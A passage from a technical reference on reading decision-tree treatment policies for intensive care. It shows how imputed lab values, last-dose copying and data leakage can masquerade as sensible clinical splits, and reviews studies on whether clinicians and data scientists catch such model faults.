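The high oxygen ratios again involve the imputed average. Gennatas and colleagues credit Caruana and Tan, who also co-wrote the missing-values paper, with pointing this out, so it is not an independent discovery. They add the link to intubation. Of the patients without an oxygen ratio, 94% had no breathing tube, compared with about 40% of patients with a ratio. Among patients with a ratio above 337, 4.6% of those without a tube died, compared with 13% of those with a tube. The clinicians' low estimate was about right for patients without a tube, but intubated patients dominated the rule.

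Clinicians' mistakes caused six of the twelve disagreements. A disagreement shows where to look, but someone still has to investigate who is right.

Removing the rules with the most disagreement made the model slightly worse on other patients from MIMIC-II, but better on the same patients after the maintainers had recoded their records, and on new patients from 2008 to 2012. The smaller set of rules also reached its best performance with about 400 training cases, compared with 800 for the full set. Performance fell when Gennatas and colleagues kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, and removing rules gave no benefit when they trained and tested on MIMIC-III. The experiment shows that clinicians can help a model keep working under new coding and in later years, but it didn't test a move to another hospital, because all the patients came from one.

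Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) brought the design closer to a treatment decision in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*. Their rules predict whether doctors can successfully take a child in intensive care off a breathing tube. They divided each disagreement between a rule and the clinicians by the spread of the clinicians' ratings, so the more the clinicians agreed with each other, the less weight the final model gave to a rule that conflicted with their view. The researchers could only speculate about why the rules and the clinicians disagreed.

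### An antibiotic tree that looks right

*POETREE* by Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) gives the best example from a treatment tree. They used behavior cloning to predict whether doctors would prescribe antibiotics to 4,222 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III. The tree could use eight variables: temperature, white-cell count, heart rate, blood pressure, haematocrit, haemoglobin, creatinine and potassium. It split on temperature and white-cell count. Fever and an abnormal white-cell count are standard signs of infection, so a clinician can check the tree against what doctors are taught.

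This apparent success for readable trees owes a lot to the data. Pace and colleagues removed every patient with a missing value in any of the eight variables, or with non-consecutive measurements. All the remaining patients had their white-cell count measured, so a tree can't separate them by whether the test was done. The eight variables also include no drug doses or fluids. No algorithm could have produced an explicit split on missing tests or past doses from these data, so the tree can't show whether the method avoids such splits.

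The exclusion may also have changed which patients the tree describes. Figures from Gennatas and colleagues show roughly how large this effect can be, since dropping everyone without an oxygen ratio would have raised the share of intubated patients from about 30% to 60%. The effect on the antibiotic tree is probably smaller because most of its eight variables are more routine, but the remaining patients are still those whom staff measured regularly. A fairer test would restore the excluded patients, add columns for missing tests, and check whether temperature and white-cell count still rank highest.

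The printed tree also leaves something out. POETREE keeps a running summary of the patient's history, and this moves the cut-offs from one time step to the next. If a split gives temperature the weight w, and b′ combines a fixed number with the effect of the history, the cut-off is

temperature > −b′ / w

With invented values of w = 2 and b′ = −76, the cut-off is 38.0 °C. If the history raises b′ to −75, the cut-off falls to 37.5 °C. Pace and colleagues interpret this shift as an adjustment for patients who already seemed likely to have an infection, which is plausible. But the history is a row of numbers without clinical names, so if it contained a shortcut, the reader would see only a slightly different temperature.

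Each split in the trained tree also weighs all eight variables together, and the printed version keeps only the one with the largest weight. The basic version of this simplification lowered accuracy on the antibiotic task from 79.9% to 75.9%. The model's AUROC was 0.68, so the eight variables probably leave out much of what leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics.

Pace and colleagues asked five clinicians how well they could understand the different models, using a tree about brain scans for Alzheimer's disease rather than the antibiotic tree. POETREE scored 8.3 out of 10. An ordinary tree without any history scored highest, at 9.3, even though its AUROC for predicting the scans was only 0.53, barely better than guessing.

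### What the successes have in common

In the cases where reading the model exposed a fault, the fault affected a variable that people could see, and the model contradicted what someone with medical knowledge expected. The data that Gennatas and colleagues started with had no column for intubation, although the other columns could predict it with 97% accuracy. They found it because it distorted the coma score and the oxygen ratio, which were visible. The amount of reading matters too. The early-warning system in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* started with 3,198 rules and still had 389 after automatic filtering, about three times as many as the fifteen clinicians rated.

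Clinical knowledge also varies between readers. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* compared classifiers trained on the separate judgments of 11 intensive-care experts. On outside data, the classifiers' average agreement was 0.255, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The experts seemed to agree more on predicting death than on other decisions, so readers may agree more easily that an asthma rule is wrong than that a vasopressor dose is wrong.

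Some warning signs take less medical knowledge to recognise. In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana warns that sudden jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy. For instance, a split at exactly 65 mmHg in a cloned tree may reflect a blood-pressure target that staff follow.

Faults are hardest to find when they match what the reader expects. In the study by Gennatas and colleagues, the oxygen ratio was the most important variable both for a random forest and for the clinicians. The clinicians saw the ratio as a measure of lung function, but in the forest it served as a proxy for intubation. Anyone who checked only the list of important variables would have been reassured by the agreement.

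Treatment trees have the same problem. Clinicians would probably object to a policy that recommends minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, as some learned policies do. But the split "lactate measured, so give a vasopressor" goes in the expected direction. A clinician who knows how the ward works has good reason to find it sensible, whatever experiments show about how well people spot model errors in general.

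## The view that reading a tree is an unreliable check

Inspecting a tree means reading its splits and judging whether they make sense. This can work for a split called "lactate measured?", because the column's name is accurate and a reader can question why it is there. It is less likely to work when the same information is in a column called "lactate", which a clinician expects to describe the patient's physiology.

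### Missing values that look like thresholds

Suppose a hospital's records contain 1,000 four-hour windows, and staff measured lactate in 400 of them. The median result is 1.8 mmol/L, so the designer of the tree fills the other 600 windows with 1.8. The laboratory reports lactate to one decimal place.

| Lactate in the state | Windows | Windows without a test | Vasopressor given |
|---|---|---|---|
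| 1.7 or less | 195 | 0 | 39 (20%) |
| 1.8 | 610 | 600 | 34 (6%) |
| 1.9 or more | 195 | 0 | 117 (60%) |

A tree can separate these rows with two questions, "lactate above 1.85?" and "lactate above 1.75?". Of the windows between the two cut-offs, 98% have no lactate result, so together the questions in effect test whether lactate was measured. This is easy to miss because the column appears to contain only physiology and both cut-offs look like clinical thresholds. The first is close to the 2 mmol/L that doctors commonly use to define a raised lactate.

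A careful reader could still notice that patients at 1.8 received the drug less often than patients with lower lactate, which makes no medical sense. But the reader has to compare the two cut-offs to see this, and questions about blood pressure or urine output may come between them. A short tree may have room only for the cut-off at 1.85, so the reader sees one threshold that looks sensible, although nobody tested three-quarters of the patients below it.

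Suppose a second hospital uses the tree and fills in missing lactate values with its own median of 2.1. All its untested patients then fall above 1.85, and the tree sends them towards a vasopressor, though probably nobody was worried about most of them. If the second hospital tests everyone, a patient with a real lactate of 1.8 gets advice based on the untested patients. In the invented records, doctors gave the drug in four of the ten windows with a real result of 1.8, but in only 30 of the 600 without a test.

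This could easily happen with real records. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, used hourly records of 40,336 intensive-care patients from two American hospital systems. On average, 71.9% of the values were missing. Of the 26 laboratory variables, 25 were missing in more than 90% of patient-hours. Hourly rows exaggerate how much is missing, since a test that staff run every four hours is missing three-quarters of the time. But the median time between laboratory measurements was five hours, so four-hour windows would also have many missing values.

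The team trained the same type of model, which adds up many small decision trees, to predict sepsis from ten versions of the data. Nine versions used different imputation methods. The tenth kept the gaps, and the model learned at each split which way to send patients without a value. Each model then flagged the 10% of test patients it ranked at highest risk. The researchers compared the lists with the Jaccard index:

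J = patients on both lists / patients on at least one list

If two lists have ten names each and share six, their overlap, J, is 6/14, or about 0.43. When the pipeline carried the last reading forward, its list overlapped with the others at 0.40 to 0.45, so about four in ten flagged patients changed. The lists from the remaining eight imputation methods overlapped with one another at 0.50 to 0.75. Of the 28 pairs among those eight methods, 22 had no statistically significant difference in AUROC, the usual score, so comparing scores gave little indication that the lists differed.

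One pair of models is directly relevant to the lactate example. The model trained on averages had an agreement of 0.67 with the model that kept the gaps, compared with only 0.40 to 0.54 for models trained with the other imputation methods. A likely reason is that averaging fills every gap in a column with the same value, so a tree can still identify the gaps. Siddappa and colleagues did not examine the cut-offs, so this is an inference. Their models also predicted sepsis and did not recommend treatments, and the lists changed mostly for patients who never developed sepsis.

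Carrying the last reading forward misleads in a different way, because the number is a real measurement but may be old. Staff tend to order tests when they are worried, so the last result is often abnormal, and a patient's record can show a lactate of 4.6 for hours after the patient has recovered. The longest gap between laboratory measurements in these records was 326 hours. The AI Clinician's pipeline limits how long it carries a reading forward, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

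Siddappa and colleagues leave open whether forward filling preserves a useful warning or just repeats a stale one. In a comparison with one other method, septic patients flagged before the recorded onset by forward filling alone had a median warning of five hours, while those flagged by both methods had warnings of 22 to 26 hours. The extra detections therefore came late, which gives some reason to suspect stale values.

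### Deleting a column may leave its signal

Even when someone finds a suspicious split, deleting the column and growing the tree again may not fix the problem if another column contains nearly the same information.

Take the earlier invented example of 100 windows, in which splitting on "lactate measured?" reduced impurity by 0.14 and splitting on blood pressure reduced it by only 0.05. The designer deletes the lactate column but keeps one for whether staff measured arterial blood gases. Staff often run both tests together, so the two columns agree in 90 of the 100 windows. Suppose staff measured blood gases in 40 windows and doctors gave the drug in 22 of them, compared with 8 of the other 60. The reduction is then

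0.42 − 0.40 × 0.495 − 0.60 × 0.231 ≈ 0.08

The replacement still splits the data better than blood pressure, so it becomes the first split. The designer can delete that column too, but the next replacement may have a name that makes the shortcut harder to recognize.

Clinical records contain many variables that can stand in for others. In the data that Chen, Gennatas and their colleagues studied, a missing bilirubin value predicted a missing sodium value, and other columns predicted intubation. The SOFA score can likewise stand in for the vasopressor dose after a designer deletes the dose column.

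Those cases show that a replacement is often available, but not that a model will use it. A more direct test is to remove an important feature and measure how performance changes. Pulavarthy, Kudamala and colleagues (2026) did this in *Machine Learning for Pre-Culture ESBL Risk Stratification to Guide Empiric Antibiotic Selection*, using 132,955 bacterial cultures from 12 hospitals. Their model used 45 features to predict whether bacteria would produce ESBL, a group of enzymes that break down many common antibiotics. They ranked the features with SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to each prediction. Neighbourhood deprivation was one of the two dominant predictors, yet removing it lowered the AUROC by only 0.027.

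Other features may provide much of the same information as deprivation, so the model could still treat people from poorer areas differently. Or deprivation may have added little useful information, despite its high rank. The small loss fits both explanations. Telling them apart would require checking how well the remaining features predict deprivation, and whether the new model's predictions still vary with it.

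When a designer deletes a column and retrains a model, its advice can change for reasons unrelated to that column. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* examined a neural network that recommended treatment for septic patients. Changing either the input features or the random seed, which sets the starting point for training, could significantly alter the learned policy. A designer who gets different advice after deleting a column therefore can't assume that the deletion caused the difference, or that it removed the shortcut.

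Correlated columns also make the original tree harder to interpret. The algorithm prints only the column that scores best at each split, even if another scores almost as well. A column can therefore be missing from the tree because a near-copy scored slightly higher, and a reader who looks only for suspicious names will miss the connection between the two.

### An accurate copy keeps the fault

Some policy trees are copies of a more complex policy. In the workshop paper *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles (2025) trained neural networks on sepsis records from MIMIC-III to estimate the long-term value of each treatment, then distilled the networks' policies into shallow trees. The trees had a fidelity of at least 0.998, and agreement with clinicians rose from 0.231 for the first network to 0.906 for a later version. Neither fidelity nor agreement with clinicians measures whether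 the policy relies on shortcuts.

Fidelity is the share of states in which the tree and the original policy choose the same action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), which has nothing to do with medicine, writes it in a form equivalent to

fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[tree(xᵢ) = policy(xᵢ)]

The bracketed term is 1 when the tree and the network agree on state xᵢ and 0 when they don't. The formula doesn't measure whether the treatment helps or what a column actually records. Suppose a network gives a vasopressor whenever lactate differs from the fill value of 1.8. A tree with cut-offs at 1.75 and 1.85 copies it perfectly, so its fidelity is 1. If the designer replaces those splits with clinically better ones, fidelity falls.

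A shallow tree can reach a fidelity of 0.998 only if the original policy is almost as simple on the test records. The network may have found a few sound clinical rules, but a tree can also easily copy a policy that repeats the last dose or rarely changes its recommendation. If a network recommends the same action in 95% of windows, a tree with no splits already has a fidelity of 0.95.

A reader who finds a fault in the tree needs high fidelity to tell whether the network has the same fault. High fidelity makes the tree a good guide to what the network does on similar records, but the reader still has to recognise the fault.

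The rise in clinician agreement came from the networks' training, before anyone fitted a tree. Lan and colleagues added behavior cloning to the objective, which in general has this form:

training loss = error in estimated value + λ × penalty for departing from clinicians' choices

A larger λ makes the network imitate the clinicians more closely, so the method should produce higher agreement with them. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) goes further and derives its candidate sepsis policies from a tree-based model of clinicians' behaviour.

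A shortcut can increase a policy's agreement with doctors. If doctors on a ward usually treat the patients they test, a policy that relies on whether a patient was tested will match their decisions more often than one that ignores testing. Lan and colleagues also report that the closer imitation did not reduce the policy's estimated value. But that estimate comes from records of past care, where the same habits affect both the treatments and the test results.

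### How well people notice faults

These problems would matter less if readers were good at noticing when a model had learned something strange. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment closest to the lactate example. Using American census data, they changed the age of 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 to 38, the average age in the data. This produced a spike in the model's predictions at 38.

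Researchers gave 11 data scientists the data, a model and a tool for interpreting the model, and asked about the relationship between age and income. Four noticed the problem. Only three noticed that the data included education twice, once as a category and once as a number, which can make each column look less important than education really is.

Six participants used a readable additive model of the kind that had exposed faults in the pneumonia data. The other five used SHAP to explain a model too complex to read. Caruana, a leading supporter of readable models, co-wrote the paper, so the result is hard to dismiss as an attack on them. Still, four out of eleven is a very rough estimate, and no participant read a decision tree.

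Participants also leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing suspicious things about it. More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept nonsensical explanations. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, later interviewed and observed 23 data scientists and also found experts more cautious than novices. So it matters who reads the tree, although someone experienced with models may not know how a ward orders its tests.

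Much larger experiments have measured people's understanding of a model separately from their ability to catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 members of the public to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price, and the model used either two features or eight. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models almost always gave the same rounded price, so that they could compare the effects of presentation.

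The model added $350,000 for every bathroom. To see whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced too high. In the first experiment, of 1,250 participants, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model best predicted its output. But those who saw the weights of either model corrected the inflated price less than those who didn't (p = 0.003).

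The same result appeared with 750 new participants and lower prices. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price. The researchers suspect that information overload keeps people who study the weights from noticing how odd the apartment is.

This experiment was very different from intensive care. The participants were not experts, and the fault lay in one unusual case rather than in the training data. But it shows that people can understand how a model calculates its answer and still miss that the answer is wrong. Shortening the model may not help either. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affects people's ability to identify the more accurate model.

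Clinicians have medical knowledge that the apartment participants lacked. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations helped clinicians resist a biased model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions with or without image-based explanations.

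Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, but it does rule out a full recovery. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians saw these highlights and still did much worse than they had alone. A tree might give them a better chance of noticing such a shortcut, because a written split is more specific than a highlighted area on an X-ray.

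*Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 228 critical-care physicians made treatment decisions in six written sepsis cases, using three designs for presenting AI information. Their decisions moved towards the AI's advice, but the AI had no significant effect on the quality of those decisions. The physicians adapted and improved poor advice more easily when they saw it directly and with fewer options, which suggests that presentation affects whether doctors can correct a bad recommendation.

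Other teams have studied similar decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* had intensive-care doctors choose fluid and vasopressor doses, with AI advice that sometimes came with a list of influential features. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* gave doctors safe and unsafe recommendations for six simulated sepsis patients. In both studies, doctors judged a dose for a particular patient, whose data could show that the dose was wrong, whereas someone reading a tree has to judge a general rule without a patient to compare it with.

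| Experiment | Readers | What they judged | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | Data scientists | A model of income | Average age in place of real ages |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Members of the public | Predicted apartment prices | A price that was too high |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians | Predicted diagnoses | A systematically biased model |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Critical-care physicians | Sepsis treatment advice | Poor advice |

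None of these experiments asked anyone to find a charting artifact in a policy tree, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Researchers could test this by growing a tree from records with a known fault, such as filled-in lactate values, and asking intensive-care doctors which splits they would trust. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar deception, in which researchers scrambled the explanations for ten cases without telling the clinicians. For now, the claim that inspection fails on policy trees rests on the mechanisms and on experiments with other models.

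### Checking one split at a time

Supporters of readable models can reply that most of these readers didn't know where to look, and that a tree makes it easy to show them. The apartment experiments partly support this. In the last of the four, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments. The disadvantage of seeing the model's weights then essentially disappeared.

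An earlier experiment in the series asked 1,000 participants for their own estimates before introducing the model. Those who saw the weights were better at correcting mistakes than people who saw them in the first two experiments. The researchers think that estimating first helped people notice the strange apartments. A clinician could similarly write down what should lead to a vasopressor before seeing the tree.

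A designer can also give the reader specific facts about each split:

- how many patients on each side had a real measurement, and how old it was
- what value the pipeline used to fill the gaps
- whether the column records the patient's body, a machine setting or a staff decision
- which other columns would have separated the patients almost as well

In the invented hospital, the first item would be enough. A reader who learns that 600 of the 610 windows between 1.75 and 1.85 had no lactate test doesn't need to find the pattern in the cut-offs. The same count works when the pipeline fills gaps with varied estimates, which don't pile up at a single value, but the designer must record which values the pipeline filled.

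This check is practical only for a small tree. A tree with five levels of questions has at most 31 splits, which a clinical team could go through in a meeting. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* were fifteen levels deep and had about 1,800 splits each. A person could read any one of those splits, but reviewing all of them with a clinician would take much longer.

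A reader can have all the facts about a variable and still not know what a split on it means. For example, the last vasopressor dose may be a real entry with an accurate name and no filled-in values, but the tree could be using it either as a sign of the patient's condition or to repeat the last order.

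## Whether a split on past treatment follows the patient or repeats the last order

Suppose doctors decide 1,000 times whether to give a vasopressor in the next four hours, and they give it 200 times. A tree trained by behavior cloning can split on the dose in the previous window or on blood pressure.

| Question | Answer | Decisions | Vasopressor given |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a vasopressor in the previous window? | Yes | 200 | 180 |
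| | No | 800 | 20 |
| Mean arterial pressure below 65? | Yes | 250 | 120 |
| | No | 750 | 80 |

Before any split, the Gini impurity is 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32. The two questions reduce it by

- last dose: 0.32 − 0.20 × 0.180 − 0.80 × 0.049 ≈ 0.245
- low pressure: 0.32 − 0.25 × 0.499 − 0.75 × 0.191 ≈ 0.052

The last dose is easily the best split, so the tree uses it first. A tree that stops there recommends the drug to everyone already on it and to nobody else. This copying rule matches the doctors in 180 + 780 = 960 of the 1,000 decisions, so it is 96% accurate. The other 40 are the 20 decisions in which doctors started the drug and the 20 in which they stopped it, so the rule is wrong every time treatment was started or stopped.

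Growing the tree further may not help. Suppose 135 of the 800 patients who were off the drug had low pressure, and 16 of the 20 starts were among them. Then 12% of the patients with low pressure got the drug, compared with 0.6% of the other 665. The algorithm can add a split on low pressure because it makes the groups purer, but a leaf normally recommends its most common action, which is "no vasopressor" in both leaves.

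The same thing can happen among the 200 patients on the drug. If 115 of them had low pressure and 104 of those stayed on it, then 76 of the other 85 also stayed on it, and both leaves recommend continuing. The finished tree splits on blood pressure on both sides and still makes the same 40 mistakes.

AUROC doesn't reveal the problem. The copying rule scores 93.8%, while blood pressure alone scores 71.9%. Adding a blood pressure split below the last-dose split raises the score to 96.9% without changing any recommendation. The score rises because AUROC depends on how patients are ranked by their leaf's probability of treatment, and a leaf at 12% ranks above one at 0.6%. A doctor would learn more from a tree that showed the 12% than from one that showed only "no vasopressor".

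### What the published trees rely on

Real trees show a similar pattern. Matsson and colleagues trained trees to imitate four kinds of medical decision and varied the trees' inputs. Two are intensive-care decisions, one about fluids and vasopressors for sepsis and the other about fluids and sedatives for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The table gives the trees' average AUROC as a percentage.

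| Decision | Current observations | Previous action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment | 78.2 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| COPD treatment | 74.7 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| Drug class for rheumatoid arthritis | 58.8 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| Brain scan for suspected Alzheimer's disease | 53.9 | 53.8 | 54.3 |

In both intensive-care tasks, a tree that used only the previous treatment did far better than one that used only the patient's current condition. Adding the current condition to the previous treatment gained 1.5 points in sepsis and 1.0 in COPD. More history hardly helped, and the best sepsis tree, which also used totals over the stay and details of earlier windows, reached 92.6. The previous action did not help predict brain scans, presumably because a scan is a single order rather than a continuing treatment.

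The gap between 78.2 and 90.6 partly reflects which observations the sepsis trees had. The paper's appendix lists 18:

- age, sex and earlier illnesses
- heart rate, three blood pressures and shock index
- haemoglobin, urea nitrogen, creatinine and urine output
- lactate, pH, bicarbonate, base excess and the oxygen ratio
- SOFA, the organ-failure score

The 18 variables are well under half of the AI Clinician's 48, and they leave out temperature, breathing rate and the coma score. A small neural network reached 84.1 with the same 18, so even these contain more information about treatment than the tree extracted.

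SOFA could distort the comparison in the other direction. The list contains no doses, but any norepinephrine gives a patient at least three of SOFA's four points for circulation, while low blood pressure without a drug gives only one. If the score comes from the same four-hour row as the treatment, which the data format suggests, a tree can partly infer the treatment from the score. The 78.2 would then overstate how well the patient's physiology predicts treatment. Regrowing the tree without SOFA would show how large the overstatement is.

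The previous action alone did so well that Matsson and colleagues wondered whether average AUROC was a reliable measure, so they broke the sepsis results down, using stage of treatment for the trees. The previous action predicted treatment poorly in the early windows but well in later ones. They suggest that patients may stabilise and that clinicians then reuse the same treatment.

The previous action can't help in the first window. The team entered a dose of zero wherever the earlier treatment was unknown, so every patient has the same value there. Someone who arrives from another ward on norepinephrine looks the same as someone who has never had it. But the median patient contributed 13 windows, so the first one has little effect on the average score.

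Matsson and colleagues used logistic regression instead of trees to compare types of patient. They grouped patients by how fast their NEWS2 score, a summary of vital signs, rose or fell on average, and compared each regression with a more complex model that used the full history. When the regression had only the previous action, its AUROC was 10.5% lower than the complex model's for the patients whose scores fell fastest and 9.2% lower for those whose scores rose fastest, but only about 7% lower for the two steadier groups. The researchers expected treatment to vary more in the two fast-changing groups. When the regression also had the current observations, its AUROC was 3% to 4% lower in all four groups.

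So the last dose predicts least well early in a stay and in patients whose condition is changing, which is when a doctor is most likely to want advice. These results don't isolate the windows in which somebody changed the treatment. When the team did isolate them for arthritis, a near-optimal tree needed around 30 leaves, while a tree given only the previous action could have at most 5 to 10. A very small tree is enough to repeat the last order, so a reader who prefers short trees may choose one that does little more than that.

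### Separate trees for whether to switch and what to choose

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, by an overlapping team, shows how the previous action can shape a whole tree. In a standard tree for arthritis, the previous action dominates the left side and divides it into a separate subtree for each type of treatment. The same clinical questions then recur across these subtrees.

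The team replaced this with two trees. The first predicts whether a patient will switch treatment. The second, trained only on switches, predicts the new treatment. If s is the probability of a switch, and q(k) is the probability that a patient who switches will move to treatment k, the combined prediction is

P(k) = 1 − s, if k is the previous treatment

P(k) = s × q(k), for any other treatment

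In arthritis this raised the AUROC from 92.0 to 92.8, and a third tree for the first treatment raised it to 94.9. In sepsis the two-tree version scored 86.0, slightly below the standard tree's 86.9, and the third tree raised the score to 86.8. The team attributes the difference to arthritis visits being months apart, which lets a doctor first decide whether to switch and then choose a drug. Intensive-care staff give fluids and vasopressors continuously, so the decision doesn't divide as naturally.

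The 25 treatment levels probably make the first tree's task harder still. With the AI Clinician's boundaries, a rise in norepinephrine from 0.21 to 0.23 counts as a switch, while a rise from 0.23 to 0.44 doesn't. The tree therefore has to predict a mixture of real decisions and small adjustments. A tree that predicted only whether the drug would start or stop might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

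The standard sepsis tree here scored 86.9, compared with 92.1 in the earlier paper, although both trees could use previous doses. The data here cover only the first 24 hours of each patient's record, instead of up to 72. A lower score on shorter records fits the finding that the last dose predicts treatment better later in a stay, but the two studies also differed in their patients and training settings.

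A common training setting can prevent a tree from recommending any change. The team required each leaf to hold a minimum share of the training rows, and tried values from 1% to 5%. At 5%, a leaf in the invented example needs at least 50 decisions. With only 20 starts in the data, starting can never be the most common action in a leaf, and the same goes for stopping. The tree therefore has to repeat the last order, whatever the other columns contain. A designer might reasonably choose such a minimum because it stops the tree from learning chance patterns in small groups.

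Evaluation on old records may not reveal copying either. The team built a sepsis policy that always recommends the treatment with the highest probability under its cloned model. They estimated its value at 74.1 on a scale from −100 to +100, against 71.6 for the doctors. The effective sample size, roughly the number of patients who contribute to the estimate, was 64, compared with 2 to 19 for four policies trained by reinforcement learning. The team wanted the policy to stay close to what doctors did, because records can't support a reliable estimate for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

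In each time window, the evaluation multiplies a patient's weight by the probability that the policy would make the doctor's choice. A policy that always repeats the last order gives any change of treatment zero probability, so one change reduces the patient's weight to zero. The estimate then comes entirely from patients whose treatment never changed, many of whom were probably never ill enough to need a vasopressor. Weighting can correct for this only to the extent that the recorded variables show who was ill, and it can't correct for the absence of patients who needed a change if none remain in the estimate.

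### When the tree makes the decisions

The copying rule is 96% accurate only while doctors keep making the changes. A patient might stay for 13 windows and receive norepinephrine in windows 4 to 9. If the rule copies each previous dose from her record, it makes two mistakes, one when her doctor starts the drug and one when her doctor stops it. If staff follow the rule from the beginning, she starts without a vasopressor and the rule never recommends one. It then makes six mistakes, one for each window in which her doctor would have given norepinephrine, and she goes without the drug the whole time she needs it.

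Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs by imitation know this problem well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive by imitating a person whose car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the program's input includes the light, it can learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driving very well. But when the program drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. Removing the dashboard from the input means the program has to learn when to brake from the road instead.

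They call this *causal confusion*. The learner mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause, and giving the learner more information can make it perform worse. In some experiments, they added the previous action to the screen of a video game. The imitators matched the recorded play but scored worse when they played themselves.

In intensive care, the last dose influences the next one, unlike the dashboard light, which has no influence on the driver. Deleting the dose column would therefore remove a real reason for the decision.

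Several causes can still produce the same 180 continuations out of 200. The patients may have needed the drug, or nobody may have reviewed the order since the night shift. The last dose may also reflect something a doctor saw at the bedside and never recorded. A cloned tree learns the same split in each case because the doses are its only data. Only the patients' need for the drug is a good reason to tell another doctor to continue it.

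De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train a policy that could work with different sets of possible causes, then find the right set by letting the policy act or by asking the expert. Asking is more practical here, because offline data is meant to avoid letting an untested policy treat patients. A designer could write cases in which the copying rule and a tree without the last dose recommend different treatments, such as a patient on norepinephrine whose pressure has been 80 for eight hours, and ask intensive-care doctors what they would do. The answers would show what doctors think should happen, which may differ from what they do in practice.

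### A dose from the current window

The copying rule uses a dose that the doctor already knows. Leakage is a different fault, which occurs when the dose column covers the same window as the decision. If the example's state includes the vasopressor dose for the next four hours, the question "dose above zero?" separates the 200 treated cases perfectly and reduces the impurity by the full 0.32. On a ward, those four hours haven't happened yet, so the column is empty or zero and the tree recommends no vasopressor for any patient.

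Accuracy close to 100% is a warning sign of a leak, but some leaks are much harder to spot. Total fluid since admission, fluid balance and SOFA all combine the current treatment with other information. If any of them includes data up to the end of the window, it partly reveals the treatment the tree is supposed to predict, though its name doesn't make this obvious. Filling gaps in the data can also cause a leak. For the COPD data, Matsson and colleagues sometimes filled gaps with readings from later in the stay.

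The AI Clinician may have this fault, because its published description includes doses in both the state and the action but doesn't make clear whether they cover the same window. Anyone who grows a tree from this pipeline can check by comparing the dose columns with the treatment label. If they match in every row, the state contains the treatment the tree is meant to predict. Matsson and colleagues used the AI Clinician's code to prepare their data but took the previous action from the preceding four hours, so their dose columns avoid this leak.

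One repair is to pair the patient's state at the end of one time window with the treatment given in the next. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) do this with four-hour windows in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They fill missing values only with the patient's earlier readings or, if there are none, with a median from the training data. A tree could use rows arranged in the same way, although their policy instead uses a language model to propose doses and a separate model to choose among them by estimated outcome.

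This prevents the leak but not copying, since the state still includes the highest vasopressor dose and total fluid up to that point. It may even encourage copying. The invented patient from the start of this reference had two low pressure readings after midnight, and her doctor started norepinephrine at 01:45. With the shifted rows, the tree has to predict this start from the state that ends at midnight, which includes neither reading. The next state, which ends at four, includes the drug and a recovered pressure of 77. Such rows often leave out the reason a drug was started but include its dose, which a tree can use to predict that the drug will be continued.

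*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* uses a different fix, which its team describes as rare in reinforcement learning. They divided the records into one-hour windows. When a treatment fell inside a window, they ended the window at that moment and moved any later measurements into the next one. For the invented patient, the window that began at one o'clock would end at 01:45 and contain the pressure of 58, so the answer to "below 65?" would be yes, as it was for her doctor. The team used this method for a neural network, but it doesn't depend on the type of model.

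### Sicker patients receive more treatment

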